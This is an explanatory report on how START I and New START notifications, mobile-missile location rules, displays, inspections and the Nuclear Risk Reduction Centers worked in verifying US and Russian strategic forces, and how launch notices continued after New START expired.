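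The messages about launchers were necessary because New START counted only what was actually deployed. START I had presumed that launchers were full, so the number of deployed missiles depended on the number of launch tubes on submarines. As a result, some missiles in a storage bunker counted as deployed while others beside them did not. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a State Department fact sheet from the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists this among the anomalies that New START removed. Suppose a submarine with 24 tubes is in the shipyard and its missiles are in a bunker with 30 spares. Under START I, 24 of the 54 missiles in the bunker counted as deployed, but the count didn't refer to any particular 24. Under New START, none of the 54 counted as deployed, and each had its own number.

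According to the fact sheet, the new messages would also give each side a much better view of how the other operated and maintained its forces. That seems right, at least for maintenance. A recipient that kept every message could work out how long a missile had stayed in its silo before it needed repair, and how many silos were usually empty. The United States expected to have up to two Trident submarines in long overhaul at any one time, and Russia could see from the messages which missiles had been removed from them.

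Warheads were the main gap. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* notes that the five-day rule covered every change in the database except changes in data on warheads. If a state took a warhead off a missile just after the cut-off for one update, the change would first appear in the next update. The cut-off for that update came about six months later, and the state then had another 30 days to send it. The published figure could therefore be about 214 days old, compared with five days for an empty silo. The negotiators could accept this delay because inspectors received current figures for a base when they arrived there.

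Recorded locations could also be slightly more out of date than before. A missile's departure and arrival each changed the number at a facility, so the owner had to report each within five days. If the journey took 30 days, the other side might not learn of the arrival until day 35. In one case the two sides agreed to leave the recorded location wrong. Russia tested missiles at a range in Kazakhstan that was not a listed facility, and the database still listed a missile sent there at the facility it had come from. Russia had to tell the United States separately, within five days, that the missile had left.

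### The numbered formats

New START's Annex on Notifications, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, contains 42 standard formats, numbered 2 to 43. Format 2 restates the whole database every six months, and Format 3 reports a change in it. The sender had to fill in every field unless the format marked it "if applicable".

Each message began with an identification such as RNC/SOA 15-0212/3. RNC stands for the Russian side (the American code is ANC), and SOA, for strategic offensive arms, shows that the message was sent under the treaty. The rest identifies it as Russia's 212th message of 2015, in Format 3. The annex allowed four digits for the running number, so each party could send at most 9,999 messages a year, or about 27 a day. It allowed three digits for the number of items in a message, so a message could cover at most 999. Some of the formats print four places for the number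 of items and others only two, which suggests that nobody expected the limit to matter. Apart from the ceiling on warheads, whose changes needed no message, the treaty's highest ceiling was 800.

Besides helping with filing, the running number let the recipient detect missing messages. If message 0214 arrived right after 0212, the recipient knew it had missed 0213, even if it did not know what that message was about.

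### Format 3, field by field

In a hypothetical case, a Russian missile with serial number 318 stands in silo 7 at a base with 60 deployed missiles. On 12 May 2015, a crew lifts it out to look for a fault. Russia has until 17 May to send a Format 3 notification.

| Field | Entry | What the recipient does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | RNC/SOA 15-0212/3 | Files the message and checks for gaps in the numbering |
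| References | The number of the message that reported the missile's installation | Finds the earlier event |
| Type, category and, if applicable, variant or version | The type of missile 318 | Picks the right line of the database |
| Location of the change | Name and coordinates of the base; designation and coordinates of silo 7 | Picks the right base and silo |
| Unique identifiers, in separate lists for deployed and non-deployed items | 318, as non-deployed | Changes the status of this missile and no other |
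| Change in number, and total after the change | −1 deployed; 59 remain | Compares the total with its own |
| Facility changed | Blank | Would use it if the facility itself had changed |
| Date of change | 12-MAY-2015 | Dates the new entry |
| Remarks | Removed for maintenance | Learns the reason, if the owner gives one |
| End | RNC/SOA 15-0212/3 again | Can see that the message is complete |

The format allows several data changes, labelled A, B and so on. Here the owner would use a second set of fields for silo 7, which has become a non-deployed launcher.

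The most useful field is probably the total after the change. The recipient already had a figure of 60 for this base, and 60 − 1 = 59, so the two records agree. If its figure had been 61, the totals would have differed by one, and it would have known at once that its entry for this base contained an error, without waiting up to six months for the next full database. The check worked only where something changed, since the recipient got no totals for a base with no changes.

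### One missile from the factory to the repair plant

The earlier history of missile 318, and what happened to it next, would have produced these messages:

| Date | Event | New START message | Latest date for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2014 | The missile leaves the production plant | Format 9, exit from a production facility | 1 March 2014 |
| 8 March 2014 | It arrives at the base and goes into storage | Format 3 | 13 March 2014 |
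| 20 March 2014 | A crew installs it in silo 7 | Format 3 | 25 March 2014 |
| 12 May 2015 | A crew removes it | Format 3 | 17 May 2015 |
| 14 May 2015 | It leaves for the repair plant | Format 3 | 19 May 2015 |
| 17 May 2015 | It arrives there | Format 3 | 22 May 2015 |

The journey to the repair plant took only three days, so the owner could have reported the departure and the arrival in one message, sent by 19 May. That would make five messages in fifteen months, most of them sent because something unusual happened. A missile that worked properly would have gone into its silo after three messages, and might then have appeared only in the six-monthly updates for years.

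START I would have provided less information. It required a report of each completed transit, the first by 10 March 2014 and the second by 19 May 2015. The first deadline was three days earlier than New START's. But the installation and removal would have left the count of deployed missiles unchanged, and the transit reports would not have included a serial number because this missile was built for a silo. The other side would have known that one missile of this type had gone to the repair plant. If a missile of the same type had come back a month later, the other side could not have told from the reports whether it was the same one.

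If the plant could not repair missile 318, its owner might have decided to destroy it. The owner would have reported the missile's move to the elimination site in another Format 3. It would then have had to announce the elimination at least 30 days ahead in Format 21, report the start within five days in Format 22, and report the end within five days in Format 23. All three formats have a field for the serial number, so the recipient could close that missile's record. The owner could cover several missiles in one message if it gave the dates for each.

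### Correcting an unclear message

The New START annex required the recipient of an unclear message to send a Format 41, which quoted the message's number, listed the unclear elements and specified the clarification needed. The other side replied in Format 42, which could clarify, correct or modify the original. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* mentions no deadline for this reply, although it does give a 60-day deadline for answering complaints about poor recordings of missile test data.

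Suppose the message about missile 318's arrival at the repair plant gives a total of seven missiles there, but the recipient's records show six. The recipient asks about the total in a Format 41. If the owner finds that its clerk counted a missile that had left the week before, it sends a Format 42 correcting the total to six. If seven is correct, the owner has probably forgotten to report an earlier arrival, and it owes the other side a late Format 3 with that missile's serial number.

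If none of the formats fitted what a state had to report, it could send the information as free text in Format 43 or raise the problem in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed how to carry out the treaty. Either side could also ask for a session of the commission if an exchange of messages had not settled a question, and the other had 15 days to respond. A clarification could make the owner's statement clearer but could not verify it. If the owner stated plainly but falsely that missile 318 was at the repair plant, the recipient had no reason to send a Format 41 and would have needed an inspection to find out.

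## Keeping track of mobile missile launchers

A road-mobile ICBM launcher is a large truck that carries and fires one missile. Its owner builds it so that an enemy cannot find the missile in a war. But in peacetime the other side must be able to count these launchers to check that the owner is keeping to the treaty's limits. START I had to make that count possible without revealing each launcher's day-to-day location, because an enemy could have used a list of current positions to target the launchers.

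According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States originally proposed banning mobile ICBMs because it could not have located and targeted them during a conflict. Some Americans also argued that the Soviet Union might stockpile hidden missiles and use them to reload launchers that had already fired. The Soviet Union refused the ban, and the two sides settled on a limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs and rules about where the launchers could be. In practice the rules affected only the Soviet side. The United States worked on mobile missiles in the late 1980s, but it put its Peacekeepers in silos, even though the treaty classed them as a mobile type.

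### Restricted areas and deployment areas

Article VI of START I, as reproduced by FAS, allowed a state to base its deployed road-mobile launchers only in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres each. Each area could hold at most ten launchers with their missiles, all of one type. The state could not build more launcher shelters there than it needed for its declared launchers.

Each base's restricted areas lay within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of England. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* describes it as the area where launchers carry out routine movements and exercise dispersals. Deployment areas could not overlap, and each could contain only one base for road-mobile launchers, so if a satellite photographed a launcher in a forest, analysts knew which base it should belong to.

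A launcher could leave its restricted area only for one of these reasons:

| Reason | Where it could go | Limits | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement, such as training | Within the deployment area | No cap on the number of road-mobile launchers | None for road-mobile launchers |
| Relocation to another restricted area or facility | Outside the deployment area if necessary | 25 days; no more than 15 percent of launchers or five, whichever is greater, at one time | At least 24 hours before departure; within 48 hours of arrival |
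| Exercise dispersal | Within the deployment area | 30 days; no more than two in any two calendar years | Within 18 hours of the start; within 8 hours of the end |
| Operational dispersal | Outside the deployment area if necessary | None on number, length or size | One giving the start and one giving the end |

Relocations produced the most detailed messages. According to the *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty Between the United States*, the first message gave the number of launchers, the point of departure, the destination and the date. The second gave the actual dates and the missiles' serial numbers. It also listed at least one position for each launcher, with the date and time, for every four days the launcher spent outside its deployment area. A launcher that stayed outside for the full 25 days would have had at least six positions listed.

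The owner sent those positions only after the launcher had arrived, so nobody could use them to target it on the road. Analysts could still check stored satellite images to see whether the launcher had been where the owner said it was. The 15 percent cap was presumably also meant to support such checks. If a state could have had half its launchers between bases at any time, it could have explained away almost any launcher that a satellite found in the wrong place.

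For an exercise dispersal, the owner sent launchers out from one or more bases at once, as it might in a war. In its opening message, the owner gave the bases and the time but not the launchers' destinations. Launchers already out on routine movements from those bases became part of the exercise. When the exercise ended, every launcher had to be back in its restricted area unless the owner accounted for it separately.

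Operational dispersals were meant for a crisis. The owner could send out any number of launchers for any length of time, and could suspend inspections, displays and nearly all notifications except those of missile launches. The treaty could hardly have forbidden this, since a state that feared an attack would have dispersed its launchers anyway. But the owner had to announce the dispersal, which would have alarmed the other side, and all of its strategic weapons, including submarines and bombers, counted as part of the dispersal from the start. After the dispersal ended, notifications had to resume within three days and the right to inspect returned after four. The other side could also request up to two extra displays over the next 30 days.

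### A force of 300 launchers

Suppose a state has 300 deployed road-mobile launchers, 30 at each of ten bases. It needs at least 30 restricted areas, since each can hold only ten launchers. When every launcher is at home, the whole force is inside no more than 150 square kilometres, and a satellite operator knows where all of it is.

The number that may be relocating at one time is:

0.15 × 300 = 45 launchers

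The alternative limit of five helps only a state with fewer than 34 launchers. A state with 20, for example, could relocate five at once, whereas the 15 percent limit would allow only three.

Now suppose that one launcher drives out of a restricted area in the middle of its deployment area at an average of 20 kilometres an hour. If it can go in any direction, the area in which it might be is a circle that grows with the square of the time:

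search area = π × (speed × time)²

| Time since departure | Greatest distance | Search area | Compared with a 5 km² restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 km | About 1,260 km² | 250 times as large |
| 2 hours | 40 km | About 5,000 km² | 1,000 times |
| 5 hours | 100 km | About 31,400 km² | 6,300 times |
| 10 hours | 200 km | About 125,000 km² | 25,000 times |

After ten hours the launcher could be anywhere in the deployment area. The search area then stops growing, because the launcher may leave the deployment area only for a relocation or an operational dispersal. Real launchers need roads and firm ground, so the true search area would be smaller, though still very large. A country that dispersed its launchers for an exercise had 18 hours to report that the exercise had begun, long enough for the launchers in this example to reach any part of the area.

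A rough calculation shows how much protection this gave. Suppose one nuclear warhead could destroy any launcher within five kilometres of the explosion, an area of about 79 square kilometres. An attacker might need only one warhead to destroy ten launchers in a restricted area. It would need about 1,600 to cover the whole deployment area, even if none of the blast areas overlapped. START I allowed each side 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, so an attacker would use about a third of them on one base with 30 launchers.

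Under these rules, a launcher was therefore easy to count and destroy at its base but hard to find once it had left. Article VI did not cap routine movements by road, so the owner decided how many launchers were out on a given day.

### Missile trains

The Soviet Union also had the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads that it could launch from a railway car. Each missile train had a parking site in a rail garrison rather than a deployment area, and a state could have at most seven garrisons with five parking sites each. A garrison could have no more than two rail entrances, which gave satellites few places to watch, and no track inside it could be more than 20 kilometres from an entrance.

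Up to half of the rail-mobile launchers could be out on routine movements at once. Their owner had to report these movements at least 24 hours before departure and within 24 hours of return, which was not required for road-mobile launchers. The extra reports were presumably needed because no outer boundary confined the missile trains. The cap on relocations was slightly looser than for road-mobile launchers, at 20 percent or five launchers.

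All trains carrying a given type of missile had to have the same standard arrangement of cars, so that an analyst who recognised one train could work out how many launchers it carried. If part of a train was leaving for maintenance and could not return within the 12 hours allowed to prepare a display, the owner had to report this at least three hours ahead. Russia later retired the SS-24, and according to the Congressional Research Service its last base for missile trains closed in 2007.

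### Displays in the open

Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to put some of its weapons where satellites could see them. For road-mobile launchers, the request named restricted areas at one base. Within 12 hours of the request, the owner had to open the roofs of the shelters there and either park the launchers beside the shelters or move them halfway out. The launchers had to stay in view until 18 hours after the request, so satellites had at least six hours to photograph them.

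Each request could cover only areas where, in total, no more than ten percent of the owner's road-mobile launchers were based. With 300 launchers, that is 30, or one base in the example above. This cap presumably kept a state from having to expose a large part of its force at one time. If the other side used all seven requests on different bases, it could check the bases of 210 launchers in a year, but would have no requests left for trains or bombers. It could not request a display at the same base more than twice a year.

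A display was better at revealing extra launchers than missing ones. The owner had to show only the launchers that were in the restricted area, so if a satellite image showed seven where the database listed ten, the other three might have been out on a routine movement. If it showed 11, the owner had broken the treaty. But the owner had up to 12 hours' warning, enough time to drive an undeclared launcher 240 kilometres away at 20 kilometres an hour. The launcher would then have been on the road while the other side was paying particular attention to that base, and the owner would have had to move it again for every later request.

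The owner could also cancel a display because of circumstances beyond its control, such as severe weather. It had to explain why within 12 hours and, if possible, say when a new display could take place. A request for a display that was cancelled this way did not count toward the other side's seven.

### Inspections after an exercise

An exercise gave a cheating state an opportunity to mix hidden launchers with declared ones, since dozens of launchers might be moving through the forest at once. START I therefore let the other side inspect a base once the exercise was over. Inspectors counted the launchers at the base and added those that had not returned. The total could not be more than the number declared for that base:

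launchers at the base + launchers still away ≤ declared number

Suppose a base with 30 declared launchers finishes an exercise and the owner reports that three have broken down on the road. Inspectors should then find at most 27 at the base. If they find 28, there is one launcher too many, even though 28 is below the declared 30. Without the report, the inspectors could not have detected the extra launcher.

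The owner had to send that report within eight hours of the end of the exercise. For each road-mobile launcher still away, the owner had to either take the inspectors to it or give its location and explain why it was there. The inspectors could also read the serial numbers on the missiles, according to the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, so an owner would risk detection if it replaced a declared missile with a hidden one.

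The other side could not inspect a base or ask for a display there during an exercise, so an owner could have avoided an inspection by starting an exercise when inspectors were on their way. Article XIII prevented this by barring exercises at any base already chosen for an ordinary inspection until that inspection was over. Exercises were also limited to two every two years, each lasting up to 30 days, so they could block inspections and displays at a base for at most 60 days out of 730, or about eight percent of the time.

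### Limits on spare missiles

A mobile launcher might be able to fire several missiles, so START I limited the missiles as well as the launchers. Each side could have at most 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, including no more than 125 for launchers on trains. Each side could also have at most 110 non-deployed mobile launchers.

The treaty restricted where spares could be kept. A base could keep only two non-deployed missiles of each type at its maintenance facility, and had to store them apart from any spare launchers. Storage depots, repair plants and factories for a missile type had to be at least 100 kilometres from that type's deployment areas. The treaty also allowed only two transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry a spare missile and load it onto a launcher, in a deployment area for each single-warhead type based there, and 30 in total.

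In the example with ten bases and one type of missile at each, the state could have 20 spare missiles and 20 transporter-loaders close to its launchers. If it fired all 300 missiles, it could quickly reload about seven percent of the launchers. The other 230 spares, except for any in transit, would start at least 100 kilometres outside the deployment areas and would have to reach the launchers during a nuclear war. START I also banned systems for rapid reload, but the limits on vehicles and distances were easier to check than a ban on a capability.

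### Continuous monitoring at Votkinsk

These limits still depended on knowing how many mobile missiles existed. A missile in a closed building is hard to count, but every missile has to leave the factory. START I allowed each side to station monitors permanently at the plants where the other assembled missiles for mobile launchers. American monitors worked at Votkinsk, a Russian plant west of the Urals.

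The Congressional Research Service describes the arrangement as a fence around the entire plant with one restricted gate, or portal. Any vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item had to pass through the portal, where the monitors had scales and other measuring devices. Before a new missile went through, the Russian side gave the monitors its serial number. One American inspector called the work "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect.

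The monitors gave the United States its own count of the missiles produced, which had to match the number Russia reported in its notifications. An inspector who later found a missile whose serial number didn't match any that had passed through the portal would have known that the missile came from somewhere it should not have.

To make it harder for a state to assemble missiles at a second, secret plant, START I allowed the large solid-fuel motors for the first stages of mobile missiles only at listed sites. A motor with its nozzle attached could leave the missile plant only as part of an assembled first stage or a complete missile, so the owner could not legally send nearly finished motors elsewhere for assembly.

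Soviet mobile missiles travelled in launch canisters, the closed tubes from which crews fired them, so inspectors could not see the missiles. START I therefore counted every canister as containing a missile from the time it left the plant until the owner had launched the missile or removed it for elimination. An owner could not exclude a canister from the count by claiming that it was empty.

Monitoring at Votkinsk ended with START I in December 2009, and New START did not bring it back.

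### What New START loosened

Russia pressed for easier rules on mobile missiles in New START, partly because the old ones affected only its forces. It also argued that mobile ICBMs made its forces more likely to survive an attack, and the United States agreed that this was good for both sides. A state that is confident its missiles will survive has less reason to fire them early in a crisis.

| Subject | START I | New START |
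|---|---|---|
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | At most 1,100 | No separate limit |
| Non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers | At most 250 | No limit |
| Non-deployed mobile launchers | At most 110 | No separate limit, but they counted toward the 800 launchers and bombers |
| Location of deployed mobile launchers | Restricted areas and deployment areas | Based at an ICBM base, but free to go elsewhere |
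| Plants that assembled mobile missiles | Continuous monitoring | Notice 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left |
| Elimination of a road-mobile launcher | Remove the launch mechanism and cut 0.78 metres off the chassis | Remove the launch mechanism; the chassis could stay in use at a declared facility in a different colour or pattern |

The largest change was to the location rules. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the treaty restricted where a launcher was based, meaning where it received its routine support, but not where it was on a given day. The analysis compares launchers in the field with submarines on patrol, and explains that the treaty permitted the launchers' "unhampered operation" because this made them harder to destroy. The Congressional Research Service writes that deployed mobile ICBMs "must be located only at ICBM bases",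 but this seems to be a slip.

Under START I, an analyst who saw a road-mobile launcher 300 kilometres outside its deployment area in a satellite image could treat it as a violation unless the owner had announced a relocation or an operational dispersal. New START removed this useful test, because the launcher might have been on a field deployment.

### The dispute over reloads and rail launchers

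Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, criticized the new rules less than three weeks after the signing in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (Ford, 2010). He pointed out that the treaty limited deployed missiles and all launchers, but not missiles in storage. Russia could therefore keep as many spare mobile missiles as it wanted, and their warheads would not count toward the limit of 1,550. He noted that earlier negotiators had thought a crew might reload a mobile launcher in less than four hours. He read the treaty as allowing a launcher to travel with one or more spare missiles and the vehicles needed to load them.

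Ford was right about the number of spare missiles. But New START allowed them only at listed facilities or in transit between them, so Russia would have broken the treaty by sending spare missiles into the forest with a launcher in peacetime. The rule would not have stopped Russia from doing so once a war had begun.

The treaty's defenders thought this unlikely as well. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia would have had to keep spare missiles and loading equipment in the field and use them quickly while under American nuclear attack. Russia had not practised this and seemed unlikely to try it for the first time in a nuclear war. The limit of 800 also prevented Russia from putting all its spare missiles on new launchers. That limit is a good safeguard against a sudden build-up in peacetime, but a weaker one against reloading, which uses the same launcher twice. On reloading,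 the defenders relied mainly on their judgment of what was practical.

Ford's other objection was that missile trains might escape the limits, even with missiles on board. New START defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carried it, but a railway car needs a locomotive to pull it. Ford invited the Obama administration to correct him if he had misread the text.

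The defenders had the stronger argument. The treaty limited all ICBM launchers, and it defined an ICBM launcher as any device intended or used to contain, prepare and launch an ICBM. A railway car with a launcher on it fits that description. The defenders said the treaty did not define a rail-mobile launcher because neither country had any. If Russia built one again, the two sides could use the Bilateral Consultative Commission to decide which inspection and elimination rules applied to it.

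### The loss of the monitors

The end of monitoring at Votkinsk was a more serious loss for verification. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, whose subtitle calls the treaty's verification a "Potemkin village", lists continuous monitoring of mobile missile plants among START I's measures. Under New START, the United States learned that a missile was about to leave the plant only from Russia's own 48-hour notices. If Russia had sent a missile out without a notice, the United States would have had to spot it by satellite or find it later in an inspection, whereas monitors at the portal would have seen it leave.

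The Congressional Research Service gives two reasons why the United States accepted this. After 15 years of START I, the United States was much more confident that it knew how many mobile missiles Russia had, because it had kept count as they entered and left the force. Russia was also adding fewer than ten missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had produced dozens a year in the 1980s. Russia might have trouble keeping even the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed.

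At that rate of production, cheating on a large scale would have been difficult. To hide 50 extra missiles over New START's original ten years, Russia would have had to build five more each year than it declared, raising its output by at least half. An increase that large at a well-known plant might have attracted attention even without monitors at the gate. But New START did not limit how many missiles either side could build, so cheating would have stayed this difficult only while Russian production stayed low.

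## How the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers sent notifications

Nearly all START I and New START notifications passed between two government offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) in Washington and Moscow, which did not decide what to report. On the American side, military units drafted the messages about their own missiles and bombers, and their headquarters checked the drafts, so a message was normally ready to send when it reached the Washington center.

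A few items bypassed the centers. Site diagrams went through diplomatic channels, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. New START also had four formats that inspectors used during a visit and handed directly to their escorts.

### The 1987 agreement

Some members of Congress first proposed a center of this kind in 1982, and the Reagan administration established it in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The leading advocates were Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who wanted American and Soviet officers to work side by side to keep a crisis from turning into a nuclear war. The agreement the two governments signed in Washington on 15 September 1987 instead created two national centers, each run by its own government, with a direct link between them. They opened in April 1988.

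The American center is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Each government decides how to staff its own center, and both keep people on duty around the clock. The agreement also provided for representatives of the two centers to meet at least once a year. The American center is now called the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center because it also handles messages under other agreements. A bill before Congress in 2026, H.R. 8086, would give the American center a basis in statute.

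The original link carried faxes, which could include maps and diagrams as well as text. It used two satellite circuits, one on the international INTELSAT system and the other on the Soviet STATSIONAR system, so a fault in one system did not have to cut the connection. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States also set up links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, since all three had become parties to START I.

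The centers are separate from the hotline, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline is for the leaders, who can write whatever they want and would normally use it only in an emergency. The centers' staff mostly exchange standard forms about routine events. A president does not need to know that a missile has gone for repair, and a message about it might cause alarm if it came over the hotline.

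### A bomber's visit under START I

The U.S. Air Force's *Administrative Tools*, part of its instructions for START I, describes how a base reported an event through a computer system called STARS. The base filled in the form for that kind of event. Every line except references and remarks needed an entry, even if only "N/A". The writer had to spell out "Air Force Base" and name the state. The base then telephoned its command to say a notification was coming. The command reviewed the message, and an office called the Central Node approved it. If STARS was unavailable, the base could fax the form.

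The Central Node also changed the message before it left the Air Force. Bases left most geographic coordinates blank, and the Central Node filled them in on faxed forms, which presumably reduced the risk of a typing error giving the wrong location for an air base. It also removed the serial numbers that the Air Force used to track individual items in its own database, because the treaty did not require them. The treaty did require serial numbers for missiles built for mobile launchers.

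The Air Force recorded more movements than it had to report. A bomber's visit to another base became reportable only after 24 hours, and the owner then had eight hours to send the notification. But Air Force units messaged each other whenever a bomber departed or arrived, and staff used a log of these messages to see which treaty notifications would soon be due. Without the log, a base might not have noticed that a visiting bomber had stayed more than 24 hours until the eight hours were nearly over.

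Times on the forms were in Greenwich Mean Time (GMT), which the American military calls "Zulu". Suppose a bomber from North Dakota lands at a base in Louisiana at 21:59 GMT on 21 December 1995 and stays for three days.

| Event | GMT | Louisiana | Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomber lands | 21:59, 21 December | 15:59, 21 December | 00:59, 22 December |
| The visit passes 24 hours | 21:59, 22 December | 15:59, 22 December | 00:59, 23 December |
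| Latest time to notify | 05:59, 23 December | 23:59, 22 December | 08:59, 23 December |
| Latest acknowledgement, if Washington sends the message at the last minute | 06:59, 23 December | 00:59, 23 December | 09:59, 23 December |

If each side had used local time, the base would have recorded the landing on 21 December and Moscow on 22 December, and the two sides could have disagreed about whether the message was late. The offices along the route also needed someone on duty at night. In this example, the eight hours began late in the afternoon at the base and ended just before midnight there, and the base, its command, the Central Node and the Washington center all had to finish their work in that time.

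Some events led to a series of messages. For each format, the Air Force's list showed which others to expect afterward. For example, if the United States planned to destroy a bomber, it announced the plan in Format 54. It might then have to report the start of the work in Format 57, the change to the database in Format 3 and the completion in Format 61.

### The route under New START

By the time of New START, the Air Force used a newer computer network, the Arms Control Enterprise System. The U.S. Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Treaties Involving Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018) describes who handled a message. For example, if a crew took a Minuteman III missile out of its silo, the United States had to report it within five days.

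| Stage | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Missile base | Staff enter the notification in the computer system |
| Global Strike Command, which runs the missile and bomber forces | Reviewers check that it is accurate and on time, and add references to earlier messages |
| Air Force Central Node, at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia | The duty officer releases it |
| Joint Staff, at the Pentagon | Staff forward it to the State Department |
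| Washington center | Watch officers send it to Moscow |
| Moscow center | Watch officers acknowledge it within one hour |

The computer ran its own compliance checks on each message. If a message failed, Global Strike Command had to contact the Central Node before sending it on. Outside office hours, the command's operations center could contact the Central Node's duty officer and release messages as instructed. New staff had to complete a formal course before processing real notifications unsupervised.

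Even a message about one missile leaving its silo took this long route, but each stage could catch a different kind of mistake. The base knew what had happened to the missile, while a reviewer who saw messages from every base was more likely to notice when one contradicted an earlier report. An error that reached Moscow could look like an attempt to hide something, so the extra work was probably worthwhile, and most New START deadlines left enough time for it.

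The Central Node also validated the Air Force's part of the New START database every month and kept statistics on notification errors. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, had a separate database on the readiness of nuclear forces, and some changes had to be recorded there too. After a reportable movement, an officer at the base had 24 hours, or until the next working day, to check the readiness entry and look into any mismatch.

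Neither check would have caught a mistake that appeared in both databases. So in the 15 days before each six-monthly data exchange with Russia, bases also had to physically inventory the Minuteman III first stages they held in storage, comparing each serial number with the database. The 2026 version of the instruction includes the same check for B-2A and B-52H bombers.

### Acknowledgement and translation

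The one-hour rule applied to receipt of the message. An acknowledgement meant that Russia had received Washington's message, but not that it accepted the contents.

The rule was still useful to both sides. If an hour passed without a reply, the sender knew something might have gone wrong and could resend the message, often days before the deadline. Once the recipient had acknowledged a message, it could hardly claim later that the message had never arrived.

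The center in Washington wrote in English, the center in Moscow wrote in Russian, and the recipient translated. The numbered formats made this easier because each piece of information had a fixed place. For example, START I's Format 26 reported the end of a missile's journey. Section G gave the arrival date, so a Russian officer could find it without knowing the English word for "arrival". The remarks line took more care to translate because the sender could write ordinary prose there.

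### Other agreements

The centers began work more than six years before START I entered into force, and at first they carried messages under older agreements. Some of their later work had little to do with counting weapons.

| Agreement | Messages through the centers |
|---|---|
| 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war | Advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond the owner's territory toward the other country |
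| 1972 agreement on incidents at sea | Warnings of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 | Data updates and notifications about shorter-range missiles, until the treaty ended in 2019 |
| 1988 agreement on launch notification | Advance notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch |
| 1989 agreement on strategic exercises | At least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year |
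| START I and New START | Data exchanges and notifications |
| 2013 arrangement on cyber incidents | Urgent questions about cyber activity that appears to come from the other country |

The 1987 agreement also let either side use the channel to send messages that no treaty required, as a gesture of goodwill.

The launch agreement is the most important of these for preventing an accidental war. Early-warning satellites and radars can detect a missile within minutes, but their data alone do not show whether the launch is a test. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement at the 1988 Moscow summit, and it entered into force on 31 May that year. It covers tests that stay within a country's own territory, which the 1971 agreement had left out. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice remains valid for four days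 from the planned date, so a short delay does not require a new one.

This duty continued even during an operational dispersal under START I, when a state could suspend most of its other messages. The exception made sense because a test during a crisis would be especially easy to mistake for the start of a war.

### What still passes between Washington and Moscow

New START notifications had already stopped in 2023, and the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended any obligation to send them. Six days later, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the treaty's main numerical limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Without the notifications, it is much harder for the United States to check that Russia is keeping to those limits.

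The duty to announce missile launches remains in place after New START's expiry. The Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026), issued seven weeks after the treaty expired, keeps its New START chapter only for information but treats the 1988 launch notification agreement as current. It describes that agreement as politically binding and of indefinite duration, and assigns two offices to coordinate the notices. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russian officials have reiterated their commitment to launch notification and to communication in a nuclear crisis.

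This is good evidence that both governments still accept the arrangement, but weaker evidence of what they do in practice, because neither document records an individual launch notice sent since February 2026.

New START covered launches, but so did the 1988 agreement, which was more than twenty years older and did not depend on it. Some commentary when New START expired made the launch notices sound less secure than they were. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko described them as a practice under New START and urged the two countries to continue it. The agreements on incidents at sea and strategic exercises also did not depend on New START, although they call for far fewer messages than New START, which followed every missile.

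The voluntary Hague Code of Conduct also calls for notice before launches and has 140 participants, including Russia but not China, North Korea, Iran, Israel or Pakistan, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). Washington has also proposed launch notices among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, but the State Department said in May 2026 that its proposals had "not yet gained consensus". That July, China tested a submarine-launched missile after giving several Pacific countries only a few hours' warning. In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, according to *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (Gokce, 2026). China rejected the appeal, which asked for the same minimum notice that Washington and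 Moscow agreed on in 1988.

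## New START notifications in practice, 2011 to 2023

The Washington and Moscow centers exchanged 1,800 notifications in New START's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or about five a day between them. By 1 February 2023 the total had reached 25,449. That was the State Department's final count before Russia suspended the treaty, as quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. Russia kept sending notifications until 28 February and the United States until 1 June, which would have added a little over 400 at their average rates.

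### Messages per launcher

The State Department updated its total from time to time. The table's figures for 2018 to 2021 come from four Federation of American Scientists posts: *New START Numbers Show Importance of Extending Treaty*, *New START Treaty Data Shows Treaty Keeping Lid On Strategic Nukes* (2019), *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) and *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021). The May 2012 figures come from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

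| Date | Notifications since February 2011 | Inspections by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | 1,800 | 36 |
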